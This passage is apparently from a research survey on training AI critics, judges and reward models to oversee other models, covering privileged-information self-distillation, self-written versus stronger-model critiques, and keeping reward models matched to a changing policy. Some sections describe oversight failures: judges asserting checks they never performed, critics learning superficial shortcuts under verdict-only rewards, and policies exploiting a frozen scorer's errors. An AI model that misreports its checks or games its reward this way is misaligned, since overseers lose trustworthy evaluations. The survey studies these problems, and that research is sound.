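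| Student in training | Teacher | Student in testing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Thinking | Thinking | 53.5% | 50.7% |
| Direct | Thinking | Thinking | 53.5% | 56.2% |
| Direct | Thinking | Direct | 15.8% | 19.6% |
| Direct | Direct | Direct | 15.8% | 15.2% |

Accuracy rose only when a thinking teacher graded direct answers. It still reached 55.4% (second row) when the solution was removed from that teacher's prompt, so most of the 2.7-point gain didn't depend on the solution. The student apparently picked up habits from the model's own thinking mode. Zhao and colleagues discovered after publication that their original experiments had a similar mismatch. The teacher's prompts had used Qwen3's thinking format, while the student's had used no chat format. Some of their gain may have come from this difference.

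The content of the hidden material sometimes hardly mattered. When Li, Xue and colleagues gave the teacher of a 1.7B model only the final answers to a set of problems, the student's score rose from 34.0% to 39.9%. When they gave it systematically wrong answers instead, the score rose to 42.2%. But adding self-distillation to ordinary fine-tuning cut the share of problems Qwen3-4B-Base solved from 34.7% to 2.0%, mostly because the model stopped producing properly formatted answers.

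Solutions do seem to help in more careful comparisons. Zhang and colleagues prepared six versions of each reference, from the bare answer to a full reasoning record of about 4,900 tokens. Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points from a thinking teacher with no reference, 1.7 from one with another problem's answer, and 3.1 from one with a polished solution. The 1.3-point advantage of the polished solution over no reference is not statistically significant after correcting for the six versions tested. For SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family, the full record added 2.0 points halfway through training, but by the end the model scored below its starting point with every version.

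In an October 2026 study from Meta, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal found that showing the teacher the solution could even hurt the student. They trained students on direct answers with a thinking teacher. By the end of training, the 4B and 8B students whose teacher saw only the problem scored 15.2 and 8.6 points higher than those whose teacher also saw the solution.

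### Partial remedies

One remedy is to change what the student copies. A variant called Purified OPSD gives less weight to predictions that come from the solution alone and keeps the target close to the original model's predictions. Qiu and Agarwal compared it with the standard method on three Qwen3 models, with thinking on for both teacher and student. After 100 training steps, the purified version scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above the starting models, while the standard version scored 1.9 to 3.6 points below them. Without the solution, the teacher in this experiment would have been identical to the student, so the gain is fairly good evidence that a hidden solution can help. In a coding experiment, the purified version scored 4.5 and 6.6 points higher than the standard one on two tests.

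Simpler changes mostly limit the damage. Kaur and colleagues turned thinking off while Qwen3-4B wrote its training responses and back on for testing, and its accuracy barely changed, at 59.0%. Li, Xue and colleagues shortened training responses from 1,024 to 256 tokens, which turned an average loss of 1.0 point across five models into a gain of 0.9. They also tried different divergences and several ways of selecting tokens, but none helped consistently across models.

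In a small pilot by Qiu and Agarwal, the teacher used the solution to write corrections to the student's errors, and the student was trained on them. The student became better at predicting such corrections. But when it had to write the rest of the solution itself, it was no better at recovering from an error than a student trained with ordinary self-distillation.

### What a self-taught judge can learn

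An overseer's teacher has to recognise mistakes, and knowing the right answer doesn't ensure that it can. With the solution in its prompt, Qiu and Agarwal's 4B teacher solved 64% of the problems it had previously failed, compared with 1% when it retried them without the solution. It also recovered from the student's errors 88.5% of the time, up from 66%. But when asked whether a partial solution was correct so far, teachers of all three sizes flagged only 13 to 25.5% of those containing an error, and the 4B and 8B teachers flagged more without the solution. These findings don't contradict the better CriticOPD results, which didn't count missed errors.

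Hidden information seems more useful to a judge when it points to something visible in the judge's own input. Hong and colleagues gave the teacher the annotators' reasons, one of which might be that a response was easier to read. The student was given both responses, so it could learn to consider readability. On subjective categories, including chat and focus, their best judges scored 2 to 9 points higher than judges trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct verdicts. In mathematics, where the criterion is obvious but hard to apply, their larger judge scored 84.2% on one test, compared with 87.4% for reinforcement learning.

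Copying everything the teacher preferred also narrowed the range of criteria the judges used. Hong and colleagues therefore ignored the 70% of positions where the annotator's reason had most increased the teacher's certainty. This raised the larger judge's overall average from 80.2% to 82.5%. Without this change, self-distillation was no better overall than reinforcement learning.

A judge can also learn which criteria to discuss without learning to assess responses on them. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained reward models that list criteria, compare two responses on each, and then choose a winner. A copy of the model, given a reference list of criteria, graded the model's text. Separately, a small frozen model judged each criterion without seeing the final choice, and the reward model was rewarded for agreeing with it. All the models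 had first imitated a stronger model's evaluations.

| Further training | Correct final choice | Criteria match human reasons | Correct on matched criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 30.2% | 58.6% |
| Reward for final choice | 74.9% | 27.4% | 54.3% |
| The same, with hidden criteria | 75.6% | 32.5% | 56.5% |
| The same, with separate checks | 76.2% | 28.8% | 63.4% |
| All three | 76.7% | 35.3% | 65.8% |

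Rewarding only the final choice improved the model's choices but made its stated reasons worse. Adding the hidden criteria made the model more likely to raise the points that mattered to people, but its comparisons on those points were still less accurate than before this training. The separate checks improved those comparisons the most.

It is reasonable to infer that a self-taught judge may claim to have checked something it never saw, though no experiment here tested this. Suppose a code critic's teacher is shown a test in which a patch crashes the export function, while the critic is shown only the patch. If nothing in the patch indicates whether it will cause a crash, the critic can learn only how often such patches do. If 60% do, its best imitation under forward KL is to report a crash 60% of the time, in the teacher's confident words, whether or not there is one. Its reports would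 be correct 52% of the time, compared with 60% if it always predicted a crash.

Some developers already watch for obvious signs of this. *VISTA* (2026) describes using another model to count how often a teacher's solutions contain phrases such as "according to the reference". In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher is instructed to use the solution for correctness but never to mention it. That may keep such phrases out of the student's text, but the teacher's confidence would still depend on a solution the student can't read. Giving the critic access to the test, or rewarding it only for claims the test confirms, would address the cause more directly.

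## Critics trained on their own critiques or on a stronger model's

A critic learns from example critiques written by people, a stronger model or the critic itself. Some will be wrong whoever writes them, so developers also need a way to select the good ones. Most experiments change the writer and the selection method at once, which makes it hard to tell which produced a gain.

### Finding a flaw and describing it

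In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to summarise part of a text, judge whether a summary had flaws, and describe those flaws. People wrote the example critiques, mostly about summaries that the models had produced. In one test, human writers deliberately put a hard-to-spot flaw into their summaries. Readers found it 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they could consult eight of the model's critiques.

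Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model could describe every flaw it could detect. They had it write two answers to the same question, then chose between them using either the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether an answer was flawed or its written critiques, which a person rated for validity and seriousness. If the yes-or-no judgement picks better answers, the model may be detecting problems that it doesn't put into words. The judgement did pick better answers for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, while the critiques did better on six-digit addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, the gap was about the same size in small and large models. Some of that gap may come from the model recognising the style of a writer whose summaries were often weak, rather than from flaws it detected but didn't describe.

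OpenAI's CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, critiques code. Contractors planted bugs in most of the programs used to train it, checking that an existing critic sometimes missed them. Critic models wrote several critiques of each program, contractors ranked them, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT on its own critiques, scored by that reward model.

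Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's critiques 62.8% of the time on bugs ChatGPT had made by itself. A person had already caught each of these natural bugs, so they were probably easier for human reviewers. But CriticGPT had also learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

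Critics trained on unaltered programs, where the mistakes occurred naturally, did much worse on both kinds of bug than critics trained on altered programs. Contractors often disagreed about which critique was better when they had no known bug to check the critiques against, and the researchers suspect that this produced a worse reward model.

CriticGPT's developers also found that critics could catch bugs that classifiers missed, the reverse of the gap found in summaries. They trained classifiers to recognise code with planted bugs. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics found the planted bug about 54% of the time.

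### Imitating a stronger critic

The simplest way to use a stronger model is to have it write critiques and train a smaller model to reproduce them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, did this for mathematics:

1. They took solutions from PRM800K, a public dataset in which people have marked each step right or wrong.
2. Qwen2.5-72B critiqued each step separately, up to the first error.
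3. It then looked at each step again, either checking it in a different way or looking for faults in its first critique.
4. Yang and colleagues kept a solution only if the second verdict matched the human mark on every step.
5. Qwen2.5-72B merged the two critiques of each step, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to imitate about 4,500 of the results.

In the test, a model had to find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there was none. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. The small model rose from 34.1 to 54.1, close to the 54.6 its teacher scored with ordinary prompting. Its training data was better than the teacher's ordinary critiques because the teacher had critiqued each step twice. Even in the data that passed the filter, the first critiques had misjudged 14% of the faulty steps, and the second critiques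 corrected them.

Yang and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning, with no further help from a stronger model. The small model wrote its own critiques and earned a reward for each correct final verdict. Its score rose to 67.1, well above the teacher's, with 40,700 human-labelled solutions, and to 63.5 with 14,200 automatically labelled ones. To make the automatic labels, a 7B model tried several times to finish each solution from various points. The labels placed the first error roughly at the step after which none of these attempts reached the known answer.

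A teacher may be unable to write a correct critique. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained critics to predict whether a proposed change to a machine-learning program would improve it, so that an AI agent could test only the promising ideas. They ran the experiments to label each change with one of five outcomes, from a big win to a loss, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the critiques. Given eight attempts per example, Gemini predicted the right outcome at least once for only 44.4% of examples. It succeeded on another 31.6% after a hint that ruled out its most common wrong answer. For the remaining 23.9%, the researchers revealed the outcome and asked Gemini for reasoning that led to it, so critics trained on these critiques learned from arguments written to fit a known answer.

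The students still did well. On a three-way version of the prediction (better, equal or worse), a 9B Qwen model's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 55.6% after imitation and to 60.7% after reinforcement learning. Gemini's accuracy was 46.6%, but the comparison disadvantages Gemini because about two-thirds of the test examples were ones whose exact outcome it had missed eight times in a row. In a fairer test, the critics chose ideas for an agent, whose average score on a set of machine-learning tasks was 38.8 with no critic, 39.9 with Gemini and 41.5 with the trained 9B critic.

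### Keeping one's own correct critiques

A model can also write its own training critiques if something else shows which verdicts are right. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) did this without human preference labels. A model answers a user's instruction, then writes a similar instruction and a good answer to that. The second answer is probably a poor response to the original instruction, so the first is treated as the better one. The judge compares each pair up to 15 times, and the developers keep one critique, chosen at random from those with the correct verdict. They train the judge on these critiques and repeat the process with the improved judge.

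Llama 3 70B's score on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known preferences, rose from 75.4 to 88.3 after five rounds of training. The same model trained in a similar way on human preference labels reached 85.6. However, most of the gain came from the first round, which used critiques written by a different model, Mixtral, and added 8.5 points. The next four rounds used the Llama judge's own critiques and added 4.4 points.

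The gains also varied a good deal between tests. On MT-Bench, another set of comparisons, agreement with people rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. On RewardBench's reasoning pairs, the self-taught judge scored 81.0, compared with 86.7 for a judge trained on human labels, perhaps because a good answer to the wrong question need not contain reasoning errors.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, used a similar filter for a reward model that writes a critique before giving a score. Their method, Critic-RM, has the model generate critiques, removes those that disagree with human preferences, and then trains the model to write critiques and predict scores together. They report accuracy 3.7 to 7.3% higher than standard reward models and judges. This supports adding critiques to a reward model, but it doesn't show whether a stronger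 model's critiques would have worked better.

### Right verdicts with invented reasons

With only two possible verdicts, a critique with invented reasons has a 50% chance of passing a verdict filter.

Suppose a judge finds the real reason in a share $s$ of its critiques, always reaching the right verdict when it does, and guesses in the rest. The share of kept critiques with real reasons is then

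$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)/2}=\frac{2s}{1+s}.$$

On easy examples, with $s=0.8$, 89% of the kept critiques are sound, but on hard ones, with $s=0.1$, only 18% are. The judge therefore trains mostly on invented reasons in the cases it most needs to learn.

Taking more samples makes this worse. A judge that guesses at random will pick the right winner at least once in 15 attempts 99.997% of the time, so almost every example passes the filter, however hard it is. A real model's attempts aren't independent, though. Random guesses among Bai and colleagues' five outcomes would have been right at least once in eight attempts for 83% of examples, but Gemini managed this for only 44.4% because it often repeated the same mistake. The filter therefore lets lucky guesses through and removes the cases a model consistently gets wrong, such as the forgotten callers in the code review example.

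More detailed labels help because they are harder to match by chance. Yang and colleagues required a correct verdict on every step, so a critic guessing at random on six steps would pass only once in 64 attempts. But about 85% of the steps in their final data were correct, and a critic that approved everything would still meet that requirement on every flawless solution. Step labels therefore protect much better against invented faults than against approval given without checking.

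Reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts has the same weakness, and the critic can learn to exploit it. Bai and colleagues compared two 9B critics, one that reasoned freely and one that had to compare the old and new programs on a fixed list of criteria. After imitation training, they had similar accuracies of 54.6% and 55.6%. After reinforcement learning on verdicts alone, the free-form critic fell to 40.3% and the critic with the list rose to 60.7%. The free-form critic had started to write shorter analyses and rely on superficial shortcuts. The list prevented the other critic from skipping comparisons, although it didn't check whether they were true.

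Checking the reasons themselves needs another source of labels, such as the separate model in Chen and colleagues' reward-model experiment. *EnGRICH* (2026) instead uses the reasons that human annotators gave, rewarding a judge for matching them. To evaluate critiques, GPT-5.5 turns the human feedback into a checklist and matches the critique's claims to it one to one. If a critique makes $a$ claims, the checklist has $h$ items and $M$ of them match, the combined score is

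$$F_1=\frac{2M}{a+h}.$$

A critique that makes four claims, three of which match items on a five-item checklist, scores 0.67. Inventing extra reasons lowers the score, and repeating a correct point doesn't raise it. If a critique identifies a real flaw that the annotator overlooked, the flaw is wrongly counted as a false claim.

### Rewarding critiques that lead to better revisions

Another way to test a critique is to have a model act on it. CTRL, the method by Xie, Chen and colleagues mentioned in the opening section, rewards a critique if the revised program passes its tests. Training has two stages. First, a copy of the critic writes critiques with information about the test results in its prompt, and the critic learns to imitate them without that information. In the second stage, the critic writes several critiques of the same program, the coder makes a revision from each, and each critique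 receives

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $R_i$ is 1 if the revision passes and 0 if it fails, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for that program. If two of eight revisions pass, their critiques each receive about $+1.73$ and the others $-0.58$. If all the revisions pass or all fail, the critic learns nothing from that program.

The table shows results on contest problems. The coder was always the same 32B Qwen model, and all the critics except GPT-4o started from that model too.

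| Critic | Problems solved | Wrong programs repaired | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | | |
| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| After imitation | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| GPT-4o | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% |

Training the critic to imitate critiques written with access to test results didn't improve the final success rate. After reinforcement learning, the critic did as well as the untrained critic had with access to the test results. It repaired about as many programs as GPT-4o did and broke fewer correct ones.

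The trained critic could also help a stronger coder. GPT-4o solved 23.0% of the contest problems with the trained critic's critiques and 21.0% with its own. But on LiveCodeBench, a set of newer problems, GPT-4o scored lower with the trained critic's critiques (33.4%) than with its own (34.8%) or the untrained critic's (35.4%).

A successful revision is better evidence that a critique's reasons are sound than a correct verdict is, because following bad advice seldom repairs a program. But the critic can still earn the reward by solving the problem itself. Yang and colleagues told one reasoning model, used as a critic for mathematics, to stop at the first error, but it often continued to the end and wrote out the correct answer. They reported its results separately because the better revisions partly reflected its own problem-solving.

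*Critique-RL* (2025) argues that rewards of this kind neglect a critic's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Xie, Chen and colleagues' results partly support this. Their critic's F1 score for judging programs rose from 61.2 to 68.6 during imitation, but only to 69.1 during reinforcement learning. The revision reward improved the critic's advice, after imitation had mostly improved its verdicts.

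Many tasks have no tests, so Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, used a judge instead. In their method, RCO, a critic writes four critiques of an answer, and the model that wrote the answer makes five revisions from each. Qwen2.5-72B compares every revision with the original answer $y_0$, in both orders. The reward for critique $c$ is approximately

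$$\mathrm{CU}(c)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathrm{PS}(y_j,y_0),$$

where $M$ is the number of revisions and PS is 1 if the judge prefers revision $y_j$, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original.

The baseline critics were trained on the same judge's direct comparisons of critiques. With Llama 2 7B as the critic, GPT-4 preferred the revised answers 70.8% of the time before training, 72.3% after baseline training and 81.1% after RCO. RCO also did better with the other four critics tested. Different training objectives may explain part of the difference between the two methods, and GPT-4's preference rate closely resembles the reward that RCO trains for. But RCO also led to more correct answers on mathematics, coding and question-answering benchmarks.

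### Critics weaker than the model they criticise

In CTRL and RCO, the critic's own text improved with help from tests or a stronger judge. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, from June 2026, tests whether the critic needs to be as strong as the model it criticises, using a method called On-Policy Critique Distillation. A strong model answers a question, a weaker one criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. The developers keep the critique only if the revision is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful. The strong model then learns by self-distillation from a copy of itself that can read the critique.

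With critiques from a 3.8B model, the 14B Phi-4 improved from 61.6% to 68.7% on IFEval, which tests instruction following. With a 1.7B critic, a 4B Qwen model improved from 38.2% to 42.7% on 121 science questions, but fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

The critiques may not account for all of the improvement, because the strong model could also reconsider its answer. In a separate experiment without training, the researchers gave Phi-4 sixteen attempts at each task and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. They also reused critiques that had previously turned a correct answer into a wrong one, when they could find any.

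| Phi-4's attempts | IFEval | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 77.8% | 83.8% |
| Revision with the weak model's critique | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| Revision with a harmful critique | 88.0% | 83.3% |

On IFEval, even the harmful critiques produced most of the improvement, which suggests that much of the improvement came from having a second try. On the science questions, the harmful critiques removed the gain completely, so the content of the critique mattered there. The researchers didn't compare the weak critic with a stronger one or with Phi-4's critiques of its own answers.

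A weaker critic can therefore be useful, at least when known answers are available to filter its training critiques. The results were less encouraging when Xie, Chen and colleagues paired untrained Qwen critics and coders of different sizes. A 7B critic reduced a 14B coder's success rate by 9% in relative terms and did not change a 32B coder's, although the critic had information about the test results. A 32B critic raised the 32B coder's success rate by 50%.

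### Who should write the critiques

Several of these critics trained first on another model's critiques and then on their own. The scores in each row come from the same test, but they can't be compared between rows.

| Critic | Before training | First critiques written by | After those critiques | After its own critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCritic, 7B | 34.1 | Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1 | 67.1 |
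| Bai and colleagues, 9B | 41.3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6 | 60.7 |
| Bai and colleagues, 35B | 36.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3 | 63.3 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator, 70B | 75.4 | Mixtral | 83.9 | 88.3 |

Every critic improved further when trained on its own text, so a critic can go beyond what it learns by imitation. But this doesn't show that its own critiques are better training text than a teacher's. DeepCritic's second stage used about nine times as many labelled solutions as its first. Bai and colleagues also used new examples for reinforcement learning, which penalises wrong verdicts as well as rewarding right ones. Further training on the teacher's critiques of the same new examples might have produced some of these gains too.

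CTRL shows that a critic can learn without a stronger model's critiques if it has tests. Its critic never imitated GPT-4o and still outperformed it on the contest problems. Xie, Chen and colleagues didn't train a version that started with GPT-4o's critiques, and that version might have been better still.

The more direct comparison by Wu and Raghunathan in the opening section favoured self-written feedback, but its teacher was the verifier's own model, not a stronger one. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) gave the same base reward model critiques from language models of different strengths. Critiques from Llama 2 7B lowered several of the reward model's scores, while those from stronger models raised most of them. This shows that better critiques help a reward model that reads them, but the reward model didn't have to learn to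 write critiques itself.

None of these experiments compares a critic trained on its own critiques with the same critic trained on a stronger model's, while keeping the artefacts, labels, number of critiques and training method the same. Even that comparison could be confounded if researchers kept only critiques whose verdicts matched the labels. The stronger model's critiques would probably cover more of the hard cases, and their advantage could come from those cases instead of from better writing. Researchers could separate the two explanations by also comparing critics trained only on cases where both models' critiques passed the filter, and by checking the reasons as well as the verdicts.

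## Keeping critics and reward models matched to a model that changes

Most of the critics in the last section reviewed work from a model that stayed the same. In practice, developers keep updating the overseen model, and sometimes they train it on the overseer's scores or comments. Its mistakes then change, and an overseer trained on the old ones may miss the new ones. Developers can respond by labelling fresh outputs, reweighting old examples, or training the two models together. The last option keeps the models matched, but both can learn the same error.

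### Correcting stored attempts and one's own

An early demonstration of this mismatch came from self-correction, in which the same model writes an answer and checks it. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini models to solve a problem, then look for errors and answer again, without telling them whether their first answer was right.

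The researchers first tried a simple method called Pair-SFT. They collected wrong answers from the original model, paired each with a correct one, and trained the model to write the correct answer after the wrong one. The wrong answers stayed the same throughout training, while the model changed. On mathematics problems, the model became better at correcting the original model's first attempts, even on problems outside the training set, while becoming worse at correcting its own.

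The table shows a similar pattern in programming. SCoRe is the method that Kumar and colleagues developed in response.

| Training | Repairs of stored programs | Own first attempt | Own second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Pair-SFT | 59.8% | 56.1% | 54.3% |
| SCoRe | 60.6% | 52.4% | 64.6% |

Pair-SFT was almost as good as SCoRe at repairing stored programs from another model, PaLM 2. But when it revised its own programs, it solved three fewer of the 164 test problems than it had on its first attempt. That drop is small, and the stored programs came from a different benchmark. The mathematics result is better evidence because it compares the two kinds of first attempt on the same problems.

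Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts removes the mismatch, but it wasn't enough by itself. The first and second answers both improved, but the gap between them didn't grow, because the model had learned to write a better first answer and then leave it alone. That strategy gets as much reward on the training problems as real correction does.

SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first rewards only the second answer and penalises changes in how the model writes its first one, so the model can earn more only by correcting better. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

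$$b=\alpha\,[r(y_2)-r(y_1)],$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\alpha=2$, for example, the second answer earns 3 for fixing a mistake, 1 for keeping a correct answer and −2 for breaking one.

On mathematics, SCoRe's accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second, while Pair-SFT's rose from 52.4% to 54.2%. When Kumar and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning in the second stage with fine-tuning on successful corrections, the gain between attempts fell from 4.4 to 2.2 points. Leaving out the first stage reduced the gain by the same amount, so practice on its own mistakes helped the model only when combined with a reward for changing its answer.

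### Why a reward model goes out of date

A separate reward model can face the same mismatch. Developers usually train it on people's preferences between pairs of responses from an early version of the model being trained. As that model's responses change, the reward model has to score text unlike its training data.

More data from the early version may not help. Suppose people prefer summaries of about 100 words, the early model writes 40 to 80, and the reward model can learn only a straight-line relation between length and quality. The best-fitting line slopes upward, even with unlimited data from the early model. Once training has pushed the summaries well past 100 words, the line should slope downward. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this mismatch makes the reward model inconsistent,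 in the sense Huszár applied to scheduled sampling, meaning that even unlimited data leads it to the wrong answer for the current model. The problem arises because no reward model represents human preferences exactly, so the best fit depends on which responses it is trained on.

Their correction reuses the old preferences and gives more weight to pairs that the current model is likely to write. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, the reward model $R_\theta$ minimises

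$$-\mathbb E\left[w\,\log\sigma\big(R_\theta(x,y^+)-R_\theta(x,y^-)\big)\right],\qquad w=\frac{\pi_i(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_i(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_1(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_1(y^-\mid x)}.$$

Here $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability, $\pi_1$ is the early model, and $\pi_i$ is the current one. If the current model is three times as likely as the early one to write one response and twice as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of six. People's preference between the two responses doesn't depend on which model wrote them, so that preference cancels out of the weight.

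Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. A larger reward model provided both the preferences and the final judgement in place of people. Trained this way, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote summaries that beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% after standard training. For a Qwen model, the figures were 89.6% and 80.5%. On a chatbot task, the gains were about 3 points.

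Much of this gain probably came from moving the reference point used in training rather than from the weights. Standard training penalises a model for moving too far from its starting point, but Ackermann and colleagues reset that point to the latest version of the model each time they retrained the reward model. In a comparison with one run per method, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. They also flattened the weights heavily to keep a few enormous ones from dominating training. They raised each weight to the power 0.001, so a pair that the current model is a million times more likely to write counts only about 1.4% more. Unflattened weights worked well in a two-dimensional toy problem, but the experiments provide little evidence about how they would work with language models.

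The formula also needs the probability that the early model gave to each response in the data. A company that pooled answers from several models, or used a model that returns only text, may not have these probabilities. Weighting also can't make up for missing examples. If the old data contain no patch with a forgotten caller, the reward model won't learn to recognise one from them, however they are weighted.

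*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses unlabelled examples of the new material instead of probabilities. The method trains the reward model to fit the old labels while making its internal representations of old and new text hard to tell apart. In moving from English to Korean, Thai or Chinese, this worked nearly as well as training on labels in the new language. It helped much less in moving from short argument fragments to full essays. The reward model's correlation with the essays' real scores rose from 0.516 to 0.577, compared with 0.857 when it was trained on labelled essays.

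### Updated and frozen scorers

Developers can keep updating a scorer during training if real verdicts are available. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, Han, Hu and Liu (2026) trained a small language model by following the gradient of a scorer that predicts whether an answer will pass a checker. After each update to the model, they refitted part of the scorer on new answers and the checker's verdicts on them. They also measured the scorer's AUROC on recent examples at regular intervals, and trained the scorer further if the figure was too low. On one set of arithmetic puzzles, the model's accuracy rose from 44.0% to 58.2%.

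Even a frozen scorer can stay useful for hundreds of training steps. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used one as the only reward for a model solving mathematics problems. The scorer gave longer answers lower scores than equally correct shorter answers to the same problem. The model stopped reasoning when it was trained on the raw scores. When the scores were corrected for length, the model's accuracy rose above the level reached by training with real verdicts, then fell back.

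Turning the corrected score into a yes or no solved the problem, and over 300 steps the model did as well as one trained on real verdicts. Once an answer is above the cut-off, raising its score further earns no extra reward, so the model has less to gain from exploiting the scorer's errors. The scorer was also unusually well matched to the model. It had learned from roughly 560,000 checked attempts in an earlier training run of the same model, and that run had continued for 100 steps beyond the version whose training the scorer then guided.

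### Updating the critic and the model together

Written critiques can go out of date too. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, propose ECHO, which trains a critic alongside an agent that carries out tasks in simulated environments:

1. The agent attempts a task, and an external scorer gives the attempt a score $s_o$ between 0 and 1.
2. The critic reads the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques.
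3. The agent tries again once with each critique, and each new attempt receives a score $s_r$.
4. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat its better attempts, and the critic more likely to write the critiques that led to them.

The reward for a critique is

$$r_c=\ln\frac{1-s_o+\eta}{1-s_r+\eta},$$

with $\eta=0.1$. Raising the new score from 0.9 to 1.0 adds 0.69 to the reward, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.18. This favours critiques that fix the last small faults.

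Li, Jiang and colleagues tested whether updating the critic mattered by freezing it and leaving everything else unchanged. The tasks were shopping on a website (WebShop), household chores (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld) and questions that require searching (DeepSearch).

| Agent | Critic | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 |
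| | Frozen | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 |
| | Updated | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 83.55 | 89.50 | 81.24 | 42.25 |
| | Frozen | 84.99 | 92.50 | 72.19 | 42.50 |
| | Updated | 89.97 | 93.75 | 85.63 | 46.75 |

The updated critic gave the best result in every column. The frozen critic was better than no critic in five of the eight comparisons, including ALFWorld with the larger agent. But on SciWorld, it left both agents 9 to 11 points below training with no critic. Li, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the agents relied too much on advice that no longer fitted their mistakes.

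However, the frozen critic seems to have been the original model, with no training as a critic. The experiment therefore compares a trained critic with an untrained one, as well as a current critic with an outdated one. Freezing a critic partway through training would separate these two effects. On WebShop, the agent with the frozen critic did well early on and fell behind later. This could be because the frozen critic became outdated, but also because the trained critic kept improving.

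There is better evidence that the critic's job changed. On WebShop, the share of critiques that gave only general guidance fell from 62% early in training to 9% late, while the share that identified a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. The agent often had trouble with basic steps in the environment early on, and later made mostly planning errors. Updating the critic also added fairly little time, since ECHO took 11 to 25% longer than training with no critic.

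### A critic for one particular model

An accurate critique is useless to a model that can't act on it. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, studied this in creative writing and research reports, where no test can show whether an answer is right. They found that a judge rated larger critics' comments more highly, but on average the same writing model improved only slightly more with larger critics than with smaller ones.

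They therefore trained an 8-billion-parameter critic for the writer model that would use its comments. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120B, read the first draft, the critique and the revision. It gave a high reward if the critique found a real weakness, the writer followed the advice and that aspect of the text improved. They then trained the writer to prefer its improved revisions to its first drafts. In the full method, the critic and writer took turns training for three rounds.

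| Critic used to train the Qwen3-8B writer | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 72.33 |
| Trained for Llama-3.2-3B | 74.62 |
| Trained for Qwen3-4B | 75.08 |
| gpt-oss-120B, without critic training | 75.41 |
| Trained for the writer itself | 75.96 |
| The same, updated as the writer changed | 76.72 |

The matched critic did slightly better than an untrained one 15 times its size. The larger critic did better than the two small critics trained for other models, so a stronger critic can be a better choice than a poorly matched one. The comparison doesn't fully isolate matching, because the writer was also the most capable of the three models that the small critics trained with. Testing a critic trained for a model stronger than the writer would show whether matching or the ability of the model it trained with mattered more.

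The critiques themselves contributed to the improvement. Before the writer was trained, revising with the matched critic's comments raised its score by 2.78 points. Revising with no critique raised it by 0.97, and revising with comments the same critic had written about a different text raised it by 0.55.

### Good scores on familiar examples

An overseer trained against a changing model can look accurate when it has learned very little. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) trained a generator to write reasoning in the style of one family of models, and a critic to distinguish this text from the family's real reasoning. The first critic, which was smaller than the generator, learned shortcuts within a few hundred steps. It scored well on held-out pairs but gave the generator nothing to learn from.

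The held-out fakes presumably came from the same generator as the training fakes, so the same superficial signs would have identified them as fake. Wang concludes that the critic should be at least as large as the generator, but gives no figures for the failure and doesn't report testing other explanations.

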